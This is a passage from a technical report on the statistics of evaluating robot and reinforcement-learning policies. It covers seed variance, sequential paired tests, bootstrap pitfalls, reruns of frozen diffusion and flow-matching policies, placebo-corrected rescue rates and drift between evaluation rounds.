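The experiments fit this pattern. For a diffusion policy tested on 60 real objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. The interval was 14% narrower than with real tests alone, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed by more than 25%. For π0 on four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about 20%. Leaving out the hardest position lowered the correlation to −0.05, and simulation no longer helped. The simulator had reproduced the difficulty of that position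 but little else about π0's real performance.

SureSim's intervals are valid for small samples if the paired scenes are a random selection from all the scenes. The additional simulated objects came from a separate library, so the guarantee depends on how closely they resemble the real ones. The method estimates one policy's average performance. An evaluator could apply the same correction to the difference between two policies, but the simulator would then have to predict which scenes one policy handles better than the other, which is harder than predicting which scenes are difficult.

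### A worked plan

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new checkpoint picks up a ball more often than the old one, and a gain of 15 percentage points would justify switching. A pilot suggests that 30% of pairs will be discordant. For a single McNemar test at the end, the paired formula gives $7.85 \times 0.30/0.15^2 \approx 105$ pairs.

The team wants to stop early if possible, so it chooses the betting test with a maximum of 140 pairs. It draws 140 ball positions at random from the whole work area and uses each one once, so it doesn't need clustered intervals. For each position, a coin toss decides which checkpoint goes first, so that changes in lighting or wear affect both equally. The person scoring the rollouts doesn't know which checkpoint is running.

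The best fixed stake is the expected gain divided by the share of discordant pairs, here $0.15/0.30 = 0.5$. The team starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new checkpoint succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. A second value tracks the opposite bet. The team stops when either value reaches 40, which limits the error rate to 2.5% in each direction and 5% in total. Ten discordant pairs in a row favoring the new checkpoint would be enough, and so would 16 favoring the new one and 4 favoring the old, since $1.5^{16} \times 0.5^4 \approx 41$.

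If the gain is 15 points and the pilot was accurate, this plan has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gain and stops after about 85 pairs on average. That is about 20 fewer pairs than the fixed test needs, but the plan could also need 35 more than the fixed test. If half the pairs are discordant, the chance of detection falls to about 50%, because a stake of one half is then too large. N-SCORE's adjustable stake is useful when the team has little confidence in its pilot.

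If neither value reaches 40 after 140 pairs, the team reports the counts and calls the comparison undecided, because the test would often miss a gain of several points. A positive result would apply only to these two checkpoints, not to the training recipes that produced them.

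## What reinforcement-learning studies found by retraining

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. During the 2010s, researchers often compared methods using five or fewer training runs. Several groups then trained unchanged methods many times to test how far such comparisons could be trusted. Most of their results date from 2017 to 2024 and come from small networks that play video games or control simple simulated robots. Researchers usually score a run by its average return, where the return is the total reward in one episode (the field's word for a rollout).

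### Comparing an algorithm with itself

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the training seed. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves, which plot return against the amount of training. The two average curves were far apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

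These two numbers are averages over the whole training curve. In a single t-test on ten scores, a t of −9.09 would have a p-value of about 0.00002. Testing at many points along the curve adds little evidence, because a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next. Only the ten training runs are independent. They can be split into two labelled groups of five in 252 ways, so without assumptions about the distribution of the scores, even the most lopsided split has a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or 0.8%.

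Both groups came from the same algorithm, so the significant result was a false positive. A valid test at the 5% level produces a false positive in one of every 20 random splits on average. Henderson and colleagues made four such splits, for two algorithms on two simulated robots, so they had about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Their example proves that two groups of five seeds can differ widely by chance, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

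Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often identical algorithms appear to differ. In their first example, two "algorithms" with five runs each on HalfCheetah differed significantly (p = 0.031), although both were the same code for DDPG, a standard algorithm. They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 finished DDPG runs and counted how often a test at the 5% level found a difference.

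With five runs per group, a bootstrap interval excluded zero in about 10% of the splits. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave false positives in somewhat more than 5%. Colas and colleagues suspect this excess over 5% arose because the scores had two peaks instead of a bell shape. They tested only one algorithm on one task, so the rates could differ for other scores.

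The bootstrap's error is roughly what theory predicts. With five runs per group, the averages of resampled scores have only $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$ times the spread they should. The interval also in effect uses the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, while two groups of five need 2.31. If scores are normally distributed, these two errors together raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 12%. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

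At five seeds, Welch's test has a small problem with false positives and a much larger one with missed differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. With five seeds each, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.10). They calculated that a test would miss a true gap of this size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. These figures assume a one-sided test, which looks for a gain in a direction chosen in advance, but the p-value is two-sided. A two-sided test would miss the gap about 64% of the time with five seeds and 31% with ten. When they used ten seeds each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

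A small pilot can also throw off the power calculation. In one of their examples, an unlucky but plausible estimate of the standard deviation from five runs suggests that seven seeds are enough when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot, which is more than most papers of the time used for the whole experiment. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues list, four used three to five runs per result, one used three to nine, and two reported only their best few runs.

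### The spread within one trained agent

The studies above give each training run one score, but Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, examined how much a single checkpoint's score varies from game to game. This is closer to the variation between rollouts of a frozen policy. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each. Each of the 150 checkpoints then played 100 games without further learning.

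Checkpoints trained with PPO on the game Breakout scored across almost the whole range available in the first level. Clary and colleagues report an average score of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error pools all 1,000 games, individual game scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so two games by the same checkpoint would typically differ by more than half the average score. Pooling also assumes that the games are independent, although each checkpoint played 100 of them.

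On Q\*bert, individual checkpoints trained with the A2C algorithm had scores with two peaks. The average score, 2,425, lay between the peaks and was among the least common scores. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when the researchers combined scores from all the checkpoints, because some checkpoints had learned to play better than others. A single average would not show whether scores varied between games played by the same checkpoint or between checkpoints. Playing more games per checkpoint would help only with the first kind of variation.

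In another case that Clary and colleagues studied, all ten checkpoints had similar score distributions. A researcher who played only a few games with each would have seen different averages and could easily have blamed the training seed. Playing 100 games with an existing checkpoint takes far less computing than training another one, so they recommend reporting the full distribution of scores for a few checkpoints.

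The study did not randomly repeat agents' actions, which researchers often do to make Atari games less predictable. Much of the variation therefore probably came from the agents' own random choice of actions, but the study did not separate this from other sources, such as differences in how a game starts.

### One hundred training runs per game

By 2021, a common test of fast learning was Atari 100k, which has 26 games and allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each. Most papers trained their method three or five times per game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game. They scored each run by its average over 100 plays of that game after training. With one variant and some extra checks, the total was 18,200 runs, which took at least 2,400 days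 of GPU time. They then drew small random samples from these runs to show how much luck could have affected the published figures.

The benchmark rescales scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Papers usually averaged the runs for each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues found that this median needs 50 to 100 runs per game to be reliable. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

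The median is also biased in small samples, because noise changes which games end up in the middle. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median shifted by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, while its average lead over a close rival was only 0.08.

Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean as a replacement. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 11.8. The mean is 1.8 because of one extreme score, the median is 0.35, and the interquartile mean is 0.4. The interquartile mean usually varies less from sample to sample than the median because it depends on half of the scores rather than only one or two.

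For error bars, they use a stratified bootstrap. With $N$ runs per game, it works as follows:

1. For each game separately, draw $N$ of its runs at random with replacement.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of all the redrawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Combining the games makes the bootstrap more reliable than in the study by Colas and colleagues. With ten runs per game, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but with three they were too narrow. Intervals for a single game's average were often too narrow even with 30 runs. The bootstrap resamples the runs but not the games, so the interval applies only to this list of games. On a larger Atari benchmark, resampling the games too made the intervals much wider.

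A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For $M$ games with $N$ runs each and scores $x_{m,n}$, it plots the share of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The height of the curve at $\tau = 1$ is the share of runs that beat the average human, and the curve crosses 0.5 at the median run's score. If no scores are negative, the area under the curve is the mean. An algorithm whose curve is above another's everywhere has the higher mean, median and interquartile mean. On large benchmarks the curves usually cross, and then the ranking can depend on which summary the researchers choose.

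### Which published rankings changed

The reanalysis also covered published runs from other benchmarks. Some claims no longer held, while others became uncertain.

| Benchmark | Published result | Result of the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | OTR scored higher than DER | DER may be the better algorithm |
| Atari 100k | CURL beat DER | DER is very probably better |
| Atari 100k | SUNRISE beat DER | Much of the gain can come from selecting the best results |
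| Atari, 200 million frames | M-IQN beat Rainbow | The intervals overlap heavily |
| Procgen | UCB-DrAC beat PLR | UCB-DrAC has a 40–50% chance of scoring higher on a random task |

Besides seed luck, differences in scoring also distorted comparisons. CURL's published score was the best of ten evaluations during training, while DER's was not chosen this way. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

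The SUNRISE paper reported the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. To test the effect of this selection alone, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy setting that changed nothing and picked the best of eight groups of runs. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage. If eight settings are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score is expected to exceed the true average by about 1.4 standard errors. This selection biases scores upward on every game, so averaging over 26 games does not remove the bias.

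The overlapping intervals are weaker evidence, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the algorithms is significant. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend computing an interval for the difference itself. They also caution that a non-significant result doesn't show that two algorithms perform equally. For example, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but was significant with more.

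### What more seeds leave unsolved

Jordan, White and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) argue that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation to be practical. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. From these runs they simulated 1,000 smaller evaluations at each of several sample sizes. With 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, the average 95% interval was still about 0.15 wide, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

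The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how the evaluation weighted the environments and baseline algorithms. The weighting that needed 10 seeds gave intervals so wide that they rarely separated the algorithms.

This standard is stricter than most comparisons need. All eight intervals have to be correct at once, and two algorithms count as different only if their intervals don't overlap. For two equally wide intervals, the no-overlap rule alone requires about twice as many runs as a direct test of the difference. A team comparing one new method with one baseline can therefore often use fewer seeds than these figures suggest.

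Jordan and colleagues also object that a benchmark can show that an algorithm worked but not why, which would remain a problem even if computing were free. Of the empirical reinforcement-learning papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91% measured performance, while about 35% included controlled experiments to understand an algorithm. They want more controlled experiments, which can often answer a useful question on a small budget. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, makes a similar case and adds that researchers should state more precisely how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematical problem it represents.

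More seeds also cannot correct a poor choice of tasks, weights or baseline code; they only make the resulting estimate more precise. Henderson and colleagues tested three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same size of network. Their average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. A new method could therefore beat TRPO easily or lose to it badly, depending on which implementation its developers used as the baseline.

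*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. One agent's success shows that success is possible, but supporting a claim about the algorithm requires many agents.

They recommend testing possible settings first, then running a separate experiment with the chosen ones. If the second experiment uses new seeds, the lucky scores that helped a setting get chosen don't count in the final comparison. They also warn against dropping poor runs as outliers. Animal researchers sometimes exclude poor performers because they know of genes that cause the problem, but reinforcement-learning researchers have no comparable reason.

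### Measurements with faster simulators

Faster simulators have since made it practical to train with more seeds. In the safe-learning benchmark *CRAX* (2026), one PPO run of 500 million steps can take 13 minutes on a single GPU. Its developers trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the error bands overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the algorithms was unclear.

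On two of the tasks, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Rare failures could produce this pattern. If one training run in ten fails, a set of three runs will contain no failures 73% of the time, giving a narrow interval around the successful runs. Even a set of 20 would contain none 12% of the time. On the hardest tasks in CRAX, the half-width of the interval with 20 seeds was still about 30% of the average score, which the developers attribute to occasional failures to learn.

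Repeating a training run with the same seed gives the same result only if the whole system is deterministic. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a robot simulator in which the learning program and the physics advance together in a single process. They trained a simulated drone to hover in five runs with the same seed and five with different seeds, and tested every checkpoint on the same 20 episodes.

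| Training runs | Average final return | Standard deviation between runs | Identical checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the same seed | 18.43 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Five with different seeds | 18.08 | 1.27 | 0% |

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite on Atari in 2021. They trained DER 100 times and then repeated the runs with the same seeds, but the scores in the two sets were barely correlated. They attributed this to GPU operations that don't always give the same result.

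The five identical drone runs count as one, so only the runs with different seeds can guide a comparison of two training methods. Given the spread of those runs, a comparison with five seeds per method would need a true difference of about 2.6 points (14% of the average return) to reach 80% power.

### What applies to a frozen generative policy

Rerunning a frozen diffusion policy, flow-matching policy or language agent leaves its weights unchanged, so the size of the seed effects in these retraining studies can't be used to estimate how much its rollouts will vary. Effects of that size may not apply to the training of many robot policies either. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own training data, so a lucky early action can change everything it learns afterwards. A diffusion policy trained on a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't have this feedback loop, though its training still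 depends on the seed.

The bias from choosing the best result does carry over. Suppose a team trains ten checkpoints that all succeed 50% of the time and tests each on 20 rollouts. The best one will score about 67% on average. Clary and colleagues recommend collecting new scores for the selected model, and in this case a fresh set of rollouts would average about 50%. The same bias arises if the team picks the best of ten checkpoints saved during one training run, or the best of ten sampling settings for one checkpoint.

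A bootstrap over only five starts will tend to give too narrow an interval, as it did over five seeds. Running more rollouts from each start doesn't fix this. A t-interval is usually safer, although a few very hard starts can make it misleading too.

The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores. When the scores are individual rollouts marked 0 or 1, this turns a 75% success rate into 100% and a 25% rate into zero. Even when applied to the success rates of whole tasks, it can hide the tasks on which a policy always fails. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean because it includes the worst results.

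A performance profile of success rates by start can show whether a policy succeeds about half the time from every start or always succeeds from half of them, but only with enough rollouts per start. With five rollouts each, a policy that succeeds half the time from every start would still succeed in all five from about 3% of starts and fail all five from another 3%.

The splitting method of Colas and colleagues also works for a frozen policy. An evaluator can run the policy 100 times, repeatedly split the rollouts into two random groups of 50, and record how much the groups differ by chance. But if all the rollouts come from one afternoon, this measures only the variation within that session. Estimating the noise between sessions requires a second test on another day, as in Cowling's study.

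## Repeat tests of unchanged diffusion and flow-matching policies

Between September and November 2026, four studies reported repeat tests of robot checkpoints with unchanged weights. Such reruns show how many outcomes change without any change to the policy. Most of the policies were π0.5 or SmolVLA, which both use flow matching.

### Two tests on the same ten placements

Cowling compared twelve pairs of tests in which one checkpoint attempted the same ten ball placements twice. The two success counts differed by 2.0 on average. If every rollout were an independent draw at the pair's average success rate, the counts would have differed by about 1.4 on average. The twelve pairs come from ten checkpoints, because one was tested three times and supplies three pairs. Two pairs contain no successes.

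The outcome changed at 40 of the 120 placements. For a pair with an average success rate $p$, independent draws would change the outcome at a share $2p(1-p)$ of the placements, for a total of 44 changes over all the pairs. The first outcome therefore helped very little in predicting the second. In the ten pairs with any successes, a success came after 39 of 56 successes and 23 of 44 failures.

The shortfall from 44 to 40 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.1 between rollouts at the same placement, though values from zero to about 0.3 also fit the data. Some of the apparent randomness may come from the operator, because the recordings suggest that in two tests the ball layouts were one placement ahead for several rollouts.

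A near-rerun in the same study gave a similar result. Cowling trained π0.5 twice with the same seed, once keeping a running average of the weights, and tested both versions on the same day. They scored 33 and 34 out of 50, but 19 of the 50 outcomes differed, nine in favour of one version and ten in favour of the other.

Cowling checks whether whole tests vary too much by dividing the variance between repeat scores by the variance that independent draws would produce. The ratio was 1.4 for π0.5, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and 2.2 for Diffusion Policy (p = 0.07). More than half of Diffusion Policy's excess comes from the checkpoint that fell from seven successes to two. Without that checkpoint, the ratio would be about 1.2. Removing the most extreme case always lowers such a ratio, but the evidence that Diffusion Policy varies from day to day depends on this one checkpoint.

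### Placebo correction of rescue rates

Reruns matter most when researchers claim to rescue failed rollouts. Sheng and colleagues built a corrector for a frozen π0.5. When a monitor detects that the arm has stalled, a small network moves the joints for 40 steps and then returns control to π0.5. On each of four simulated tasks, they ran three repeats from each of 324 starts, both with and without the corrector.

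In one task, the robot has to hit a block with a hammer. Of the rollouts that failed without the corrector, 63.5% succeeded with it from the same start. However, rerunning the unchanged policy also succeeded after 43.2% of failures, so many of the failures were bad luck at starts where the policy often succeeds.

The corrector also has to be judged on the rollouts that succeeded without it. Let $b$ be the unchanged policy's success rate, $R$ the share of failures that turn into successes, and $B$ the share of successes that turn into failures. The net change in the success rate is

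$$R(1-b) - Bb.$$

Here $b$ is 54.0%. Out of 1,000 starts, 460 fail at first and 540 succeed, and the changes are as follows.

| Second run | Failures that become successes | Successes that become failures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the corrector | 292 | 157 | +135 |
| Plain rerun | 199 | 199 | 0 |
| Difference | +93 | −42 | +135 |

A researcher who applied the corrector only to failed starts would count 292 rescues and might claim a gain of 29 percentage points, but the real gain is 13.5 points. Subtracting the placebo lowers the rescue rate from 63.5% to about 20% but leaves the net effect unchanged, because on average a plain rerun breaks as many rollouts as it rescues. The correction is therefore necessary for claims about rescue rates but not for comparisons of overall success rates.

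The placebo rate follows from the variance decomposition earlier in the report. If a start has success probability $p$, the chance of a failure followed by a success is $p(1-p)$. Averaged over starts, this is the within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$, which equals $(1-\rho)\,b(1-b)$, where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. Dividing by the failure rate gives the rescue rate of a plain rerun:

$$R_0 = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{1-b} = (1-\rho)\,b$$

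When the same policy is rerun on its failed trials, a larger share succeed if the policy is better and if its failures depend less on the starting conditions. The chance that a failed trial succeeds on a rerun can't exceed the policy's ordinary success rate.

Three runs per start are enough to estimate $\sigma_w^2$. The chance that three runs include both successes and failures is $1-p^3-(1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$, so $\sigma_w^2$ is a third of the share of starts with mixed results. On the hammer task that share was 60%, so $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.20 and the predicted rescue rate is $0.20/0.46 = 43\%$. The formula comes within half a percentage point of the measured rate on all four tasks, so a team that has already repeated each start doesn't need a separate placebo test.

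| Task | Success without corrector | Starts with mixed results | Rescued by plain rerun | Rescued with corrector | Net effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | 60% | 43.2% | 63.5% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 51% | 43.3% | 40.7% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) |
| Place an object to the left | 38.3% | 39% | 20.8% | 22.5% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) |
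| Place an object to the right | 34.0% | 43% | 21.5% | 21.5% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) |

On the QR-code task, the corrector "rescued" 40.7% of failures, slightly fewer than a plain rerun did, so a rescue rate can be misleading if it isn't corrected for rerun successes.

The corrector gives a net gain only if $R/B$ exceeds $b/(1-b)$. For the hammer task, $R/B$ is 2.2 and the threshold is 1.2. Sheng and colleagues suggest checking this on 324 pairs before deployment, but that may be too few for a task near break-even. On the QR-code task, $R/B$ was 1.31 in the first 324 pairs, below the required 1.72, but 1.61 in all 972 pairs, above the required 1.55.

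The placebo also suggests a simple alternative to the corrector, a robot that recognises its own failure and resets the scene. It would get a second attempt at every failed start without risking any success. On the hammer task that would add $0.432 \times 46 \approx 20$ points, more than the corrector did. Sheng and colleagues did not test this because their system can neither recognise failure nor reset the scene. They did test a script that moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier. The script raised success by about 15 points, and they detected no difference between it and the learned corrector. Pausing the arm changed success by less than two points.

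On a physical robot, setting a seed can't restore the scene, so they recommend repeating the rollout from the same intended layout. The placebo rate then includes the effect of small errors in placing the objects, as it should, because the corrected rollouts have those errors too.

### A smaller effect on retest

In an early test on 768 pairs from all four tasks, the corrector raised the success rate by 6.9 percentage points. Sheng and colleagues froze the configuration and their analysis rules before repeating the test on 3,888 pairs with new starts. The measured gain fell to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 5.7.

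They had used development starts to choose the corrector's training seed, how long it keeps control and how strongly it overrides the policy. Such selection favours lucky options, so some decline was likely. Chance alone could also explain the whole decline. If the early test was as noisy per pair as the later one, its standard error was about two points, and the three-point drop is only about 1.3 standard errors of the difference.

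The 3.9-point effect is an average over four tasks, and only the hammer task shows a clear gain. Without that task, the effect is 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.7.

### Drift between rounds

Sheng and colleagues also evaluated the unchanged policy in eleven rounds, launching the same code anew for each. Every round ran the hammer task three times from each of the same 108 starts, for a total of 324 rollouts per round. The highest and lowest success rates among the rounds differed by 14.5 percentage points.

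They calculate that independent sampling would spread eleven such scores over about 9 points, and suggest that running each start three times would widen this somewhat. The expected range should be lower, at about 8 points, because every round reused the same starts. Only the within-task variance of 0.20 therefore counts, which gives each score a standard error of 2.5 points. A range of 14.5 points would then occur by chance in well under 1% of such experiments.

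Something must have shifted many rollouts in the same round together. Sheng and colleagues call the extra variation drift, though the rates showed no trend over time, and they do not name a cause. The result is puzzling because their simulator is deterministic and repeats matched exactly when they fixed the policy's random numbers. Unseeded sampling noise should average out within a round if each rollout's draws are independent.

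Drift adds a term to the variance of a score. If $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the shift that all rollouts in a round share, and the starts stay fixed, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N} + \sigma_d^2.$$

Running more rollouts in the same round reduces only the variance from sampling. Judging from the eleven rounds, drift between rounds has a standard deviation of very roughly four points, so it adds about as much variance as sampling does in a test of 140 rollouts. In a test of ten rollouts, sampling alone has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so Cowling's pairs could not have revealed drift of this size.

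Counting changed outcomes does not reveal a shift in the average success rate either. Between rounds, the outcome changed at 38% to 44% of starts, which is close to the $2 \times 0.20 = 40\%$ that sampling noise alone predicts, but this match does not rule out a shift. If a policy's success probability fell from 60% to 50% at every start, the expected share of changed outcomes would be 50%, compared with 48% if it had stayed at 60%.

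The usual safeguard is to run a baseline in every round and compare the gains over it, so that shifts common to both conditions cancel. On their first 324 pairs, Sheng and colleagues found that the corrector's success rate was 15.7 points higher than the rate with pausing, which they had tested in another round. The advantage was 11.1 points after subtracting each round's baseline. This correction doubles the sampling variance because it combines four noisy scores instead of two.

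Running all the conditions together is better still. In a final round, Sheng and colleagues tested four versions on the same GPU in the same time window. For the three versions they had tested before, the gains over the baseline changed by at most 1.5 points, far less than the unchanged policy's success rate had drifted.

### Effects that a rerun can imitate

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* tests whether directly editing a few of π0.5's weight matrices can repair specific mistakes in simulated tasks. It compares the edited and unedited policies from the same simulator seeds, and it also reruns policies without changing anything. The table includes three reruns from its companion study. The last column gives the share of outcomes that would change if the starting conditions had no influence.

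| Unchanged policy | First test | Second test | Outcomes that changed | Expected if starts had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter box on raisin box | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 38% | 50% |
| Stacking blocks | 26 of 64 | 23 of 64 | 58% | 47% |
| Stacking blocks, same first test | 26 of 64 | 35 of 64 | 52% | 51% |
| Stacking blocks, separate setup | 24 of 64 | 27 of 64 | 45% | 48% |
| Stacking blocks, an edited policy run twice | 21 of 64 | 21 of 64 | 28% | 44% |

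The paper's summary figure is that about a third of paired outcomes change between runs, but roughly half changed in the companion study's reruns. In those cases, using the same seeds gave no visible benefit, so a paired comparison would have been about as noisy as one with separate starts. The cause is uncertain, but the paper lists GPU simulation that does not repeat exactly as one possible cause. The robot executes several actions between observations, which would amplify any resulting differences.

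The butter task shows why the reruns were necessary. An edit that had repaired another task scored 10 of 16 on this one, against 14 of 16 for the unedited policy, and all four outcomes that changed went from success to failure. A bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, which suggested that the edit had damaged this skill. But when the unedited policy was rerun from the same starts, it scored 8 of 16. This drop of six was larger than the drop of four attributed to the edit, and it was significant in an exact McNemar test (p = 0.031).

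A supposed improvement also disappeared on retesting. In the companion study, researchers lowered the gripper-closing threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, and stacking successes rose from 23 to 36 of 64 (p = 0.024). An unchanged rerun in the same study had reached 35. When the researchers built the same shift into the policy as a single weight and tested it on 240 pairs from seven tasks, the old and new versions each succeeded 117 times, and each succeeded where the other failed in 37 pairs.

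Some effects are far too large for this kind of noise to explain. When the policy is told to put the cube and then the banana in the bowl, it usually drops the cube early, apparently because it treats the banana as the object that belongs in the bowl. Rewording the instruction fixes most of these failures. The main edit makes the network process the original wording as it processes the clearer one. On 128 new starts, this edit raised successes from 27 to 106, turning 81 failures into successes and two successes into failures.

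The unedited policy succeeded on 21% of these starts, so by the placebo formula a plain rerun should rescue at most about 21% of its failures. The edit rescued 80%. A second test of the unedited policy on the same 128 starts gave 19 successes instead of 27, a change of eight, whereas the edit changed the number of successes by 79. A random change of the same size to the same layers brought no improvement. The researchers also ran the unedited policy first on half of the starts and the edited policy first on the other half. The gain appeared in both halves, so drift is an unlikely explanation.

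### Does the noise depend on the checkpoint?

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, measured repeatability during reinforcement learning. They trained SmolVLA on seven long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. Each evaluation ran 210 rollouts from fixed starts, and the policy added fresh noise at every flow-matching step.

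Four evaluations of one checkpoint, with only the evaluation seed changed, gave 127, 132, 118 and 115 successes, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Another checkpoint had 116, 115, 122 and 118 successes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On a different machine, the scores of the policy from before reinforcement learning had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three evaluations, while those of two degraded checkpoints had standard deviations of 6.2 and 6.8 points.

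Yardımcı and Çoğurcu conclude that the noise depends on the checkpoint. Theory partly supports this, since within-task variance differs between policies. But with 210 independent rollouts, the true standard deviation of the success rate cannot exceed 3.5 points, the value when every starting state has a 50% chance of success. The estimates of 6.2 and 6.8 points must therefore reflect either chance error or something that shifted many rollouts together.

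Luck is a reasonable explanation, because a standard deviation calculated from three scores is very imprecise. If the true value is 3.4 points, 95% of such estimates fall between about 0.5 and 6.5. The standard deviations of the study's twelve sets of repeats ranged from 0.5 to 6.8, so a single noise level could have produced nearly all of them. Even when two checkpoints are equally noisy, their three-score estimates will differ by a factor of at least 3.4, the ratio of 6.8 to 2.0, about 16% of the time.

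The total number of successes can stay the same even when many individual outcomes change. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tested one checkpoint from the same 210 starts, first with 21 simulated environments in parallel and then with 14. It succeeded 136 times in each test, but the outcome changed for 56 starts, 28 from success to failure and 28 from failure to success. They recommend comparing individual outcomes only between evaluations with the same number of parallel environments.

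The same weights scored 136 on one type of machine and 121 on another. Sampling noise could explain this gap of seven percentage points, about 1.5 standard errors. Each policy is nevertheless compared only with a baseline from the same machine, a sensible precaution that requires one extra evaluation.

### Spread between training seeds

Rerunning one checkpoint shows how much scores vary by chance, which helps in judging whether training seeds matter. In Cowling's study, two Diffusion Policy checkpoints trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds scored 6 of 10 and 0 of 10, and the second scored 0 of 10 again when retested. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 of 10, while the second scored 7 and later 2. Across all amounts of data, scores varied between seeds about three times as much as independent draws would (p = 0.02).

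The recordings help explain the gap at 100 demonstrations. Both checkpoints missed the ball on nearly every first grasp, but one recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 rollouts, while the other did so in 2 of 20. For π0.5, in contrast, Cowling detected no difference between seeds. One succeeded in 98 of 150 rollouts and the other in 32 of 50.

The spread also depends on the training method. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tried three ways of setting the random exploration noise during reinforcement learning, each with three training seeds, and averaged the last five evaluations of every run. With fixed noise, the seeds scored 31.6%, 47.2% and 51.0%. With a controller that adjusted the noise to the situation, they scored 58.5%, 56.4% and 58.9%. Each figure comes from 1,050 rollouts and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The controller's scores differ by no more than sampling would explain, while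 the fixed-noise scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Both methods used the same model, tasks and learning algorithm. Three seeds can easily miss an occasional failed training run, though, so the controller's true spread may be larger.

A training run can also fail completely on one seed. In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare their method with VLA-Adapter, a compact vision-language-action model, after training on only five demonstrations per task. They report that VLA-Adapter averaged 29.3% success on LIBERO's long tasks, with a standard error of 14.7 points. Three training runs that scored 0.0%, 42.5% and 45.5% would give these figures.

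*NS-VLA* reports 42.0% for its own method, with a standard error of 3.5 points, which is what 200 rollouts of one checkpoint would produce. The method's 12.7-point lead over the VLA-Adapter baseline is smaller than the baseline's standard error. If one of the three baseline runs did fail completely, the other two averaged 44%, slightly above the new method. The result would then suggest that VLA-Adapter sometimes fails to train on so few demonstrations, not that it performs worse in general.

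Small differences between training seeds are hard to measure. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests policies once on each of 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. At 80% success, sampling gives each score a standard error of up to one percentage point, which would hide differences of a few tenths of a point between training seeds.

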